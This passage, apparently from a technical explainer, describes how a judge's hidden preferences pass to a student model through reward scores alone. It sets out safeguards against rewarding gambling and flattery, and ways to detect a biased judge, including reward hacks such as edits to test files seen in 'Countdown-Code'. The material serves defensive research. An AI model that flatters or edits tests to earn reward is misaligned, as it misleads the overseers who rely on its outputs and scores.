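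A judge's hidden preference can also reach a student through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had students write invented words or numbers, which were scored by a judge that favoured one animal. The students never saw any text from the judge. In 17 of the 46 set-ups they could test, the students' preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges that favoured different animals.

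The changes were small. The effect size that Kim and Choi use as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They found no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They used GRPO, in which the student keeps writing new outputs, so it is an open question whether weighted fine-tuning on a fixed dataset transmits a judge's preferences in this way.

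### Safeguards

The table applies three safeguards to the gambling and flattery examples, starting from exponential weights at β = 0.2.

| Weights | Safe action chosen | Flattery after one round |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 25% | 54% |
| β = 1 | 52% | 34% |
| β = 0.2, weights capped at 20 | 70% | 41% |
| β = 0.2, rewards averaged over ten reruns | 67% | 54% |

A milder temperature and a cap help in both examples, but they also weaken the training signal for good behaviour. With this cap, an action that reliably earned 1 would get no more weight than the safe action.

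Averaging the reward over several reruns makes it depend less on luck and more on how well the model did. For code, this can mean running an unreliable test suite several times on the same patch. For a conversation with a simulated user, it means replaying the model's side with new user replies, which is harder because those replies may not fit what the model says next. Reruns don't expose a lucky guess, because the guessed answer is correct every time, and they don't remove a judge's consistent bias.

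A developer can check for a biased judge before training by labelling a sample of trajectories for traits such as flattery, length or edits to test files. If a trait's share of the total weight is well above its share of the trajectories, the weights will reinforce it. The labels should come from people or a different judge, because the original judge's labels may have the same bias as its scores. In *Countdown-Code*, comparing the files before and after each run would have exposed every hack.

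Counting traits works only for those that someone thinks to look for and that show up in the text. For hidden traits, Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student on tasks where the unwanted action is possible but not required. One test straight after imitation is not enough if more training follows, since the students in *Countdown-Code* hardly ever hacked until reinforcement learning began.
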